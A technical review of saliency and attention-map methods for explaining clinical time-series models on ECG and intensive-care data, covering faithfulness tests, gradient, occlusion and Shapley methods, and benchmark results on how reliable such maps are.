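# Saliency and attention maps for clinical time-series models, and the limits of local explanation

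## Clinical time series, sequence models, and local and global explanations

A clinical time series is a set of measurements from one patient in time order, such as the voltage of a heart trace or the blood pressures and laboratory results recorded during an intensive-care stay. Neural networks can use such a series to estimate the probability that the heart rhythm is abnormal, that the kidneys will fail within two days, or that the patient will die in hospital. The probability comes without a reason, so researchers attach an explanation, usually a saliency map, which is a grid that gives each measurement a relevance score for how much it mattered to the prediction. Some networks also contain attention weights, internal numbers that set how much each moment contributes to a weighted sum, and many researchers display those as a map instead.

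A saliency or attention map describes one prediction for one patient. A hospital deciding whether to use a model also needs to know which patterns drive the model's output across all its patients, and whether a doctor looking at a highlighted stretch of signal can tell what it means. How much maps can help with either depends on the kind of data, the kind of network, and how we define a few terms that the literature uses loosely.

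### Heart traces and hospital records

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads, each measuring the voltage along a different direction through the heart. A normal heartbeat produces a fixed sequence of shapes. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the upper chambers activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, activate, and lasts about a tenth of a second. The trace is then nearly flat during the ST segment, before the T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Doctors look at both the shapes and their spacing. A raised ST segment can be a sign of a heart attack, while missing P waves and irregularly spaced QRS complexes are the typical signs of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder.

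A digital ECG is a dense, regular grid of numbers. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes about 21,800 recordings, each covering ten seconds of twelve leads at 500 samples a second. Each recording therefore has T = 5,000 time steps and D = 12 variables, or 60,000 numbers, with a value in every cell. At 60 beats a minute, one heartbeat spans 500 time steps. The labels come from a list of 71 statements about diagnosis, waveform shape and rhythm.

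The standard public source of hospital records is MIMIC, a series of databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III, from 2015, covers over 40,000 patients. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe its successor in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. MIMIC-IV spans 2008 to 2019 and held 73,181 intensive-care stays in version 2.2; *M3* gives 94,458 for version 3. Staff record vital signs often but have laboratory results only when someone orders a test, so the gaps between values differ by variable and by patient. The timing also reflects what the staff were doing. Johnson and colleagues plot one cardiac-arrest patient whose temperature readings cluster at the start of the intensive-care stay, because staff were controlling temperature as a treatment.

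Researchers usually convert these events into an hourly grid, but the grids vary widely in how many variables they include. For a model that predicts hospital deaths, *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) reduced MIMIC-III to 31 variables over 48 hours. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) kept 70,770 variables per hour from the same database, nearly all of them empty at any given hour. Researchers must then fill the empty cells, for instance with an estimate or the last known value. Some newer models avoid this problem by taking as input a list of events, each with a time, a variable and a value.

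### From a series to a prediction

A recurrent network processes the series one time step at a time. At each step it combines the new measurements with its state, a summary of the earlier steps, to produce the next state. The best-known type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds a separate memory and three gates, which are sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The new memory is the old memory multiplied by the forget gate, plus the new content multiplied by the input gate. The output gate scales the memory to give the new state, and a final layer turns the state into a probability. Because each hour has its own state, the network can make a prediction every hour. Mincu and colleagues used a three-layer network of this type to predict acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. A blood test from the first morning can affect a prediction on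 the second evening only through all the states in between.

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. Each filter is a small grid of learned weights, say 50 time steps by 12 leads. At 500 samples a second, 50 steps cover a tenth of a second, roughly the length of one QRS complex. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the measurements underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the signal resembles the filter. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier layers, so they can detect longer patterns, such as a QRS complex followed by a raised ST segment. The network then typically averages each filter's results over time, and a final layer converts the averages into a probability. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* attributes the wide use of convolutional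 networks on ECGs to their ability to capture local shapes without hand-made features.

A transformer cuts the series into tokens, each of which may be a short patch of ECG samples or a single hospital event. The network represents each token as a vector that also encodes its time. In every layer, it computes attention weights between each token and all the others, then replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum over the whole series. After several layers, it pools the vectors and computes a probability. Because attention covers the whole series, two heartbeats eight seconds apart can interact in a single layer, without information passing through a chain of states. *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* gives this as the reason transformers may suit rhythm patterns that span many beats.

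Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, called recurrent networks generally the best strategy for time series. By contrast, *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) reports that transformers dominate recent advances for ECGs, and that state space models such as Mamba are gaining ground because the computation they need grows almost linearly with input length. Convolutional and recurrent networks are still in use. Among the large pretrained models in *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), ECGFounder is a convolutional network trained on over 10 million ECGs, and xECG uses the xLSTM, a recent recurrent design.

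Pretraining may matter more than the choice of architecture. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) compared models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The best pretrained model, ECG-FM, averaged 0.882. Among models trained from scratch, the best convolutional network reached 0.812 and the best transformer 0.784.

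On hospital records, the picture in 2026 is more mixed. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) name recurrent models, attention-based models and hybrids of the two as the three dominant families. In their tests on MIMIC-IV, a recurrent model and a transformer ranked patients by risk of death about equally well. But when predicting length of stay, the transformer was right 24% of the time and the recurrent model 59%. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to poor training of the transformer. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) worked with five models that all use attention, one of which also uses Mamba.

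Researchers developed many of the explanation methods on small recurrent networks. The mortality model in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, for example, was a recurrent network with 200 units. A method's success on such networks is weak evidence that it will work on a large pretrained transformer.

### Two meanings of "local"

Let f be a trained model and x the grid of measurements for one patient. A local explanation is a function of f and x. For example, Fan and colleagues define a saliency map as a function that takes a model and one input and returns one score per input element. A global explanation is a function of f and a population of inputs, such as all intensive-care stays in one hospital or all ECGs that the model classes as heart attacks. Its output could be a ranking of variables, a rule, or a score for a concept such as "infection", rather than a grid.

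Di Martino and Delmastro draw the contrast more loosely, saying that local methods explain single cases and global methods explain the reasoning of the algorithm as a whole. It helps to name the population a global explanation covers, because the explanation can change with it. A model that relies on pacemaker spikes whenever they are present will look very different in a pacemaker clinic than in a school screening programme, even with the same weights.

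In work on time series, "local" has a second meaning: confined to a short stretch of the signal, or sub-sequence. The two meanings are independent, so highlighting sub-sequences instead of single samples does not make an explanation global. A saliency map that highlights one heartbeat is local in both senses. A map that spreads its scores over all ten seconds of a recording because the irregular spacing of the beats drove the prediction is still a local explanation, since it concerns one patient. "Across this hospital's ECGs, a raised ST segment increases the model's estimated probability of a heart attack" is a global explanation, even though the pattern it describes lasts a fraction of a second.

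*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) uses "global" and "local" in yet another way. Its "global" test removes the measurements whose scores fall in the top 5% across the whole test set, and its "local" test removes the 50 highest-scoring measurements of each patient. Both test the same local explanations, and "global" refers only to the cut-off.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

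In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which one program classifies texts and a second highlights words as the supposed reasons. The second program highlights random content words when the classification is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions with the highlights than without, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

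The same thing could happen with an ECG. Suppose a model detects heart attacks by picking up electrical noise from the machine in the emergency department. A map that highlights the ST segment would please a cardiologist, but it would be wrong about what the model uses. The correct map would highlight the noise and so expose the fault, even though the map itself would look broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Expert opinion and medical reference standards measure plausibility. Yeo and colleagues measure plausibility by checking whether the highest-scoring cells coincide with severe values on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure, and they test faithfulness separately by changing the model's input.

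### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common tests of faithfulness come from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them as follows, where f(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class and r is the set of top-scored inputs:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of dying, and a map ranks every cell of the record by importance. Removing the top 10% of cells lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Keeping only those cells gives a probability of 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. The term "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the selected inputs suffice. A random map might have a comprehensiveness of 0.03 and a sufficiency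 of 0.50 on the same record.

The tests can disagree even when the explanation is correct, because inputs can be redundant. If the record holds blood pressure from both an arm cuff and a line in the artery, one of them may be enough to sustain the prediction, so sufficiency is low. But removing that one changes little because the other remains, so comprehensiveness is low as well. The 10% cut-off is also arbitrary. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the tests for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of inputs and average the results, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

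Their results show why faithfulness has to be measured separately from plausibility. On movie reviews, they compared scores from the model's gradients with scores from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. The gradient scores were more plausible, meaning that they agreed better with the words people had marked as evidence (0.385 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). LIME did better on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.142).

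Removing an input from a time series is harder than deleting a word from a sentence, because each cell in the grid must still hold a value. The choice of replacement values, or baseline input, can determine the result. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a signal made of regular spikes. Flattening one ordinary spike to the average creates a gap that was never in the data, and the prediction may shift because of the gap, making the spike wrongly appear important. Yeo and colleagues test three kinds of removal: deleting the event, replacing it with the variable's median in the training data, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest value in time. They consider the last the most realistic.

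"Sufficiency" also does not always refer to the same calculation. Fan and colleagues describe it as the fall in probability after removing the features that a method deems irrelevant. If "irrelevant" covers everything outside the top-scored set, this matches the definition of DeYoung and colleagues. If it covers only the lowest-scored 10%, the test is much easier to pass. In the example above, the probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.79, giving a sufficiency of 0.01, which almost any map could achieve. Fan and colleagues also combine the two tests into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which in the example is 0.45 × 0.92, or about 0.41. Sufficiency figures from different papers are comparable only if the removal rule, cut-off and replacement values all match.

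Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) shows four explanations of one film-review classification. LIME's explanation ranks last by sufficiency but first by another common test, which counts how many top-scored words must be removed before the predicted class flips. Across six such tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the best at distinguishing real explanations from random scores. That is a reason to prefer them, although beating random scores is a low standard and the study used only text.

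## How saliency maps are computed for time series, and how well they work

Most commonly used saliency methods come from image classification, where each input cell is a pixel. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a cell, while others replace the cell and run the model again. Which approach is used can determine whether a map is bright or completely blank.

Suppose an alarm takes two readings, x1 and x2, from different hours, where 0 means normal and 1 means abnormal. It computes f = min(1, x1 + x2), so one abnormal reading is enough to bring it to its maximum of 1. If a patient has two abnormal readings, then x1 = x2 = 1 and f is still 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same function to show where two popular kinds of method fail.

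### Gradients and integrated gradients

The plain gradient scores each cell by the slope of the output at the patient's actual values:

R(t,d) = |∂f/∂x(t,d)|

Here x(t,d) is the value of variable d at time t. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this score to draw saliency maps for images. It takes little compute, because one backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the scores of all cells at once. In the alarm, x1 + x2 = 2 lies well above the cap, so a small change in either reading leaves f at 1. Both readings therefore score 0, and the map is blank even though the alarm is at its maximum.

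A common variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. For the alarm, whether the scores rise above 0 depends on the noise level the user chooses, because the noise must be large enough to push the sum below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that practically never happens, and both scores stay at 0. With 0.5, it happens in about 8% of the noisy copies, and both scores rise to about 0.08.

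Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions of this kind. The method starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the patient's input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

R(t,d) = (x(t,d) − x′(t,d)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(t,d) dα

With a baseline of 0 for both readings, the path through the alarm's inputs is (α, α), and f = min(1, 2α). The gradient for each reading is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline, 1 − 0, gives each reading a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which equals f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations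 are enough.

The result depends on the baseline. If we use 0.5 for both readings instead of 0, the alarm is already at 1 at the start of the path and stays there, so both scores are 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black picture for an image classifier. Medical records have no obvious equivalent. Many researchers rescale each variable so that its average is 0 and use 0 as the baseline. In an intensive-care dataset, that baseline is the average patient, who is seriously ill.

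DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. It does this by tracking how far each unit inside the network is from its value on the baseline input. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs on every input can get different DeepLIFT scores. Integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function the network computes.

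### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion replaces a cell with a baseline value and records how much the output falls:

R(t,d) = f(x) − f(x with cell (t,d) replaced)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied occlusion to images by covering parts of them. In the alarm example, setting x1 to 0 leaves f = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so x1 scores 0, and so does x2. But if we occlude both readings together, f falls from 1 to 0 and the pair scores 1.

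Medical time series are often redundant in this way. Neighbouring ECG samples are nearly equal, and a patient with low blood pressure at 3 p.m. usually still has it at 4 p.m. Removing one cell at a time can therefore make every cell look unimportant. It is also slow, because occlusion needs one run of the model per cell. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, used intensive-care records with 231 variables at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 cells per patient. Removing whole windows of time is faster and handles redundancy better, but the user has to choose a window length without knowing in advance how long the relevant episode is.

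Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle redundancy by averaging over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The score of input i is

R(i) = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs that come before i in the ordering. The alarm has two orderings. The reading that arrives first raises f from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each reading comes first once, so each scores 0.5.

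Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a real record because n inputs have n! orderings, so programs average over a random sample of orderings. For a record of 48 hours and 31 variables, each sampled ordering still takes 1,488 runs of the model. GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP are faster approximations that combine Shapley values with gradients or DeepLIFT.

The definition also leaves open what it means for an input to be absent. One option is to fill in values from other patients without regard to the inputs that are present, which can create impossible records, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. The other is to fill in values that are likely given the inputs that are present. This avoids impossible records, but a variable that the model ignores can then receive credit because it helps to predict one that the model uses. The two options agree only when the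 inputs are statistically independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), which is almost never true of inputs in a time series.

### Why the maps conflict

Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the same answer for the first alarm only because the two readings were interchangeable. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the two methods differ. Suppose a second alarm computes f = min(x1, x2), so its output is above 0 only when both readings are, and the patient has x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, again with a baseline of 0.

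| Method | First alarm: min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | Second alarm: min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All eight results are calculated correctly. For the second alarm, the gradient is nonzero only for x1, because x1 is the smaller reading and so limits the output. Integrated gradients also give all the credit to x1, because it is the smaller reading along the whole path. Occlusion gives each reading the full score because removing either one stops the alarm. Shapley values split the credit evenly because neither reading has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their integrated-gradients result of 1 and 0 over the even split.

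Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because each is correct relative to its own assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A blank map for an alarm at its maximum may be correct about the slopes, but it doesn't explain why the alarm went off. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) require at minimum that if two inputs carry the same information, at least one of them should count as relevant. The gradient and single-cell occlusion both violate this requirement on the first alarm. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested saliency methods on networks that had learned simple combinations of AND and OR, for which one can list every minimal set of inputs that justifies an answer. Every method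 missed necessary information in at least some of the scenarios, and many gave scores above zero to inputs that were irrelevant to the answer.

### Grad-CAM on a one-dimensional signal

Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, and it scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of input cells. Let A_k(s) be the result of filter k at position s in that layer. The method has three steps:

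1. For each filter, average the gradient of the output over all positions: w_k = mean over s of ∂f/∂A_k(s). A filter whose results raise the predicted probability gets a positive weight.
2. At each position, add up the weighted filter results and set negative totals to zero: R(s) = max(0, Σ_k w_k·A_k(s)).
3. Stretch the scores to the length of the original signal and lay them over the trace as colours.

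The map is coarse because convolutional networks usually shorten the signal. If a network halves the length five times, a ten-second ECG of 5,000 samples ends up as about 156 positions, each covering 32 samples, or 64 milliseconds, which is more than half the width of a QRS complex. The filters also combine all the leads from the first layer on, so plain Grad-CAM gives one score per moment for all leads together. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) describes the output as a single value between 0 and 1 for each time step. Because of step 2, stretches that lower the probability do not appear.

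Some ECG researchers call Grad-CAM maps "attention maps", although they are not computed from attention weights. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* does this for a network that tells male from female ECGs with over 90% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the downward slope of the R wave, the tall spike in the middle of the QRS complex. Discoveries like this make saliency maps attractive to medical researchers, but they are only as reliable as the maps themselves.

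### Methods made for time series

All of these methods treat the cells for 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. as unrelated inputs. Dynamask, the method in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, replaces a value with an average of the same variable at nearby times rather than with a fixed baseline. It also searches for a good map as a whole instead of scoring cells one at a time.

The map is a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for each cell. The mask controls how much of the original value survives:

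new value = m × x(t,d) + (1 − m) × (average of variable d around time t)

A program starts with an initial mask, runs the model on the altered record, and adjusts the mask step by step to reduce the sum of two penalties. The first is large when the prediction differs from the original prediction. The second pushes a chosen fraction of the mask values to 1 and the rest to 0, so that the map highlights, say, 10% of the cells. An optional third penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring time steps to make the map smoother. The user can also look for the smallest fraction of cells that still reproduces the prediction.

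Dynamask looks for a small set of cells that is enough to reproduce the output. For the first alarm, with 0 as the replacement value and half the cells to keep, keeping x1 works as well as keeping x2. The program will return only one of these answers, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the other reading played no part.

One test used simulated series in which exactly a third of the cells determined the label. Integrated gradients marked 87% of the cells as important, and Dynamask marked 32%. Dynamask was much more precise (0.88 against 0.56, where 1 means that every highlighted cell matters), though it found slightly fewer of the relevant cells (0.70 against 0.78). On the MIMIC-III mortality model, replacing the cells Dynamask selected changed the predictions more than replacing those selected by any other method tested.

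When Dynamask replaces values with the average of nearby ones over a short window, it is good at finding sudden changes but can overlook a constant abnormality, which matters in intensive care. If a patient's blood pressure has been dangerously low and steady for ten hours, the average of the surrounding hours is just as low. Replacing the value changes nothing, so the mask can drop it without affecting the model's prediction.

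FIT, which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, developed, looks only at changes in the prediction from one time step to the next. A second model, trained on the same data, generates plausible values for measurements that are treated as missing. The score of a new measurement is then

(shift in the prediction since the previous step) − (shift left unexplained when only this measurement is known)

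Both shifts are calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a patient's risk jumps at noon and the noon lactate value alone accounts for the jump, the second term is close to zero and lactate gets a high score. If the risk is high but steady, no variable gets a high score.

Dynamask and FIT each scored highest on their own version of the same simulation, in which a hidden state determines which variable matters. In the FIT version, Tonekaboni and colleagues counted a variable as relevant only when the state switched. FIT scored 0.171 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and no other method exceeded 0.041. The Dynamask researchers counted the relevant variable at every time step, and FIT's precision was 0.44, below plain occlusion at 0.63. So we learn little from a claim that one saliency method outperforms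 another unless we know what the test counted as relevant.

For some signals, individual time steps are the wrong unit to score. A watch's pulse sensor, for example, records a wave whose frequency gives the heart rate, so no single sample contains that information. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) adapts integrated gradients to score frequencies, or the separate sources that make up a brain recording, instead of time steps.

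### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the chain of states between an early measurement and the output poses a further problem. The simplest case is a state that keeps a fraction a of its old value and adds the new measurement:

h_t = a·h_(t−1) + x_t

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives h_T = x_T + a·x_(T−1) + a²·x_(T−2) + …, so the gradient of the final state with respect to the measurement at step t is a^(T−t). With a = 0.9 and 48 hourly steps, the gradient is 1 for the last hour, about 0.08 for hour 24, and about 0.007 for the first hour, so the first day would look almost blank on a colour scale.

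The saliency map is nearly empty for the first day, which is correct for this network. The first measurement contributes only 0.7% as much as an equal measurement in the last hour, because the network retains almost none of it. If the first day should matter, the problem is in the model rather than the map.

An LSTM, by contrast, can retain an early measurement that the saliency map barely shows, because it passes its memory through a tanh curve, which flattens out towards 1. Suppose a sign of infection in hour 2 raises the memory from 0 to 3, the forget gate stays at 1 so that nothing fades, and the output gate is also 1. The final state is tanh(3) = 0.995, whereas without the sign of infection it would be tanh(0) = 0. The early measurement determines the whole output, yet the gradient is only 1 − tanh²(3), or about 0.01.

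Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how LSTM gradients fade and named the effect vanishing saliency. If we ignore the terms that shrink fastest, they show, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by approximately

o_t × (1 − tanh²(c_t)) × f_t

where c_t is the memory, o_t the output gate and f_t the forget gate. None of the three factors can exceed 1, so the product shrinks with distance. The formula overstates the decay somewhat. Along the memory itself, the first two factors apply only once, at the end, and only the forget gates multiply at every step. But even forget gates of 0.9 reproduce the decay in the simple example.

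Their experiments include both kinds of blank map. Each artificial series had 100 time steps and 100 variables of random noise, plus a block of cells with a constant added for one class and subtracted for the other. When the block lay in the first 30 steps, the LSTM classified 53.4% of the series correctly, barely better than guessing. It had not learned to use the block, so a map without the block was right. When the block lay in steps 30 to 70, accuracy was 98.6%. The LSTM must have used the block, yet the overlap between the map and the data was 0.000 on their scale. (Even a perfect map would score well below 1 on that scale, because it also counts the noise. A modified LSTM reached 0.124.)

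Ismail and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They trained models to recognise which task a person was performing, using recordings that ended with a rest period. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scored cells fell in it. The modified network's map was a better guide to what the LSTM used than the LSTM's own map. Removing the top 10% of cells according to the modified network's map lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6%, compared with 2% when the LSTM's own map was used.

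At every step, the modification gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all measurements so far, which gives gradients a short route back to early inputs. It works, but it requires training a new network, so it cannot explain an LSTM that a hospital already uses.

Transformers have no such chain of states and should suffer less from this decay. Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to a transformer that predicts circulatory failure, using data from two patients. Gradient and SHAP methods still put the highest scores on the current time step and almost nothing on earlier ones, and the maps changed markedly between two predictions five minutes apart. The maps alone cannot show whether the methods failed to detect the model's use of earlier values or the model relied mostly on the latest ones, which would be sensible for a prediction it renews every five minutes. The chosen moments also fell during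 episodes of circulatory failure, although the model's task is to predict failures that have not yet begun. Yadav and Subbian prefer methods such as Dynamask, whose maps are more continuous over time. But Dynamask can include a penalty for jumps, so smooth maps are not evidence that it describes the model better.

### The right time but the wrong variable

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues extended this approach into the first systematic benchmark of saliency methods for series with many variables in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They built 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps, and varied the background noise and the size and position of the informative cells. They tested LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, kept only models with over 95% accuracy, and compared the saliency methods with a random ranking.

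Ismail and colleagues removed the cells with the highest saliency scores and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could replace those cells with new noise from the original source, which avoids the usual problem of unrealistic replacement values. They could also check directly which highlighted cells were informative.

Many combinations of network and saliency method did little better than the random ranking. For LSTMs, there was no clear difference between the saliency methods and the random ranking. The choice of network affected map quality more than the choice of saliency method. A steep fall in accuracy was not a reliable sign of a good map. The methods whose top-scored cells caused the steepest falls often had the lowest precision and recall.

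Saliency methods often located the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly all the variables, informative or not. In a hospital record, such a map would show that something important happened at 2 a.m. without distinguishing the falling blood pressure from the normal potassium level. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers fed the same data to an ordinary image network or rearranged it into a single long variable. They could not explain exactly why combining time and variables causes the problem.

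Their repair, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and variables separately and works on top of any existing method:

1. Set all variables at one time step to zero, compute a new saliency map, and add up how much it differs from the original. The total is the score of that time step.
2. For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and again add up the changes in the map. This gives a score for each variable.
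3. Multiply the two scores to get the relevance of each cell.

With a convolutional network and plain gradients, the repair raised the combined precision and recall score from 0.331 to 0.399 on one group of datasets and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, but the maps still contained many errors. It did not improve SmoothGrad maps. The computation required also rises steeply with the size of the input. For 48 hours and 31 variables, the full procedure can require over 1,500 saliency maps to produce one, although a simpler version that scores each time step and each variable only once needs 79.

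A map can have low recall on the benchmark and still be faithful, because an accurate model may need only some of the informative cells. It is harder to justify maps that highlight noise. The benchmark also dates from 2020 and tested small networks on artificial data. But researchers still use the repair, for example in *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a study of lung scans, and they still find that maps are imprecise. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that integrated gradients mark unnecessarily large areas even on a simple artificial dataset of repeating peaks.

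### Twelve methods on real ECGs

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on ECGs, comparing 12 saliency methods at a hospital in Utrecht. The dataset held 873,710 ECGs as median beats, which are single representative heartbeats that the ECG machine computes by aligning all the beats in a ten-second recording. Nearly all of the ECGs were used for training, and the test set contained 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for each of nine diagnoses and repeated the training ten times with different random starting weights, which gave 90 models. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor model performance would not obviously explain poor maps.

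Methods with similar mathematics gave similar maps for the same model and ECG. For example, the maps from GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between maps from different families of methods were consistently low, as the alarm examples suggest.

The next test compared maps from the same method across the ten training runs. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29. (Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network.) Two equally accurate copies of the model could therefore show a cardiologist noticeably different highlights on the same ECG.

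Arends and colleagues argue that this breaks the principle that equivalent models should have equal explanations, but Sundararajan and colleagues define equivalent networks as those whose outputs agree on every possible input. Ten networks with similar accuracy do not meet that definition. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use different parts of the heartbeat. If they do, faithful maps should differ. The result is a bigger problem for using the maps to make medical discoveries. If the map from one training run highlights the end of the T wave and the map from the next does not, a single map is poor evidence that the T wave holds a sign of the disease.

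A third experiment tested whether the maps depend on what the model has learned. The researchers replaced the learned weights of one atrial fibrillation model with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map depends on the learned weights, randomizing them should remove its correlation with the original map. For most methods, the correlation did fall to about zero. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, it fell more slowly and never quite reached zero. Part of what these three methods display must therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat or the structure of the network. The test covered only one model, so we do not know how large that part is for other diagnoses.

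The last experiment replaced the highest-scored 30% of each ECG, 1% at a time, with interpolated values plus a little noise. With SmoothGrad's ranking, the AUROC fell to chance level. It fell to 0.65 for the plain gradient, DeepLiftSHAP, and the gradient multiplied by the input, and to about 0.75 for most other methods. With Grad-CAM's ranking it was still 0.92, so the model relied little on the regions that Grad-CAM had highlighted.

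SmoothGrad had the most stable maps and found the samples that were most damaging to alter, but it was one of the three methods that did not fully pass the randomisation test. These mixed results may arise because gradients measure sensitivity to small disturbances, which the last experiment added. Noise can do great harm at a sample that the model does not normally use to recognise a diagnosis. No method did well on every test, and Arends and colleagues advise researchers to treat the maps as exploratory tools.

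The study used median beats, which contain no information about the spacing between heartbeats, so its results do not cover maps of full recordings in which rhythm matters. All 90 models also shared one convolutional design. Fan and colleagues ran a comparable benchmark on hospital records, using recurrent and attention-based models.

### Reading a single map

A gradient map for an intensive-care patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.80 might highlight every variable in hour 46 and nothing in the first day. From the map alone, we cannot tell whether the first day was irrelevant or which variables in hour 46 mattered, because gradient maps often miss relevant early inputs and highlight irrelevant variables alongside relevant ones in the same time step.

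To check the map, we can replace the entire first day with plausible values from a patient in better condition and rerun the model. If the risk falls to 0.50, the model was using the first day and the map failed to show this. If the risk stays at 0.80, the model may not have used the first day, or the second day may contain the same information. Replacing the relevant variables on both days would help distinguish these two cases. For hour 46, we can replace the variables one at a time and then in related groups, such as all the blood pressures.

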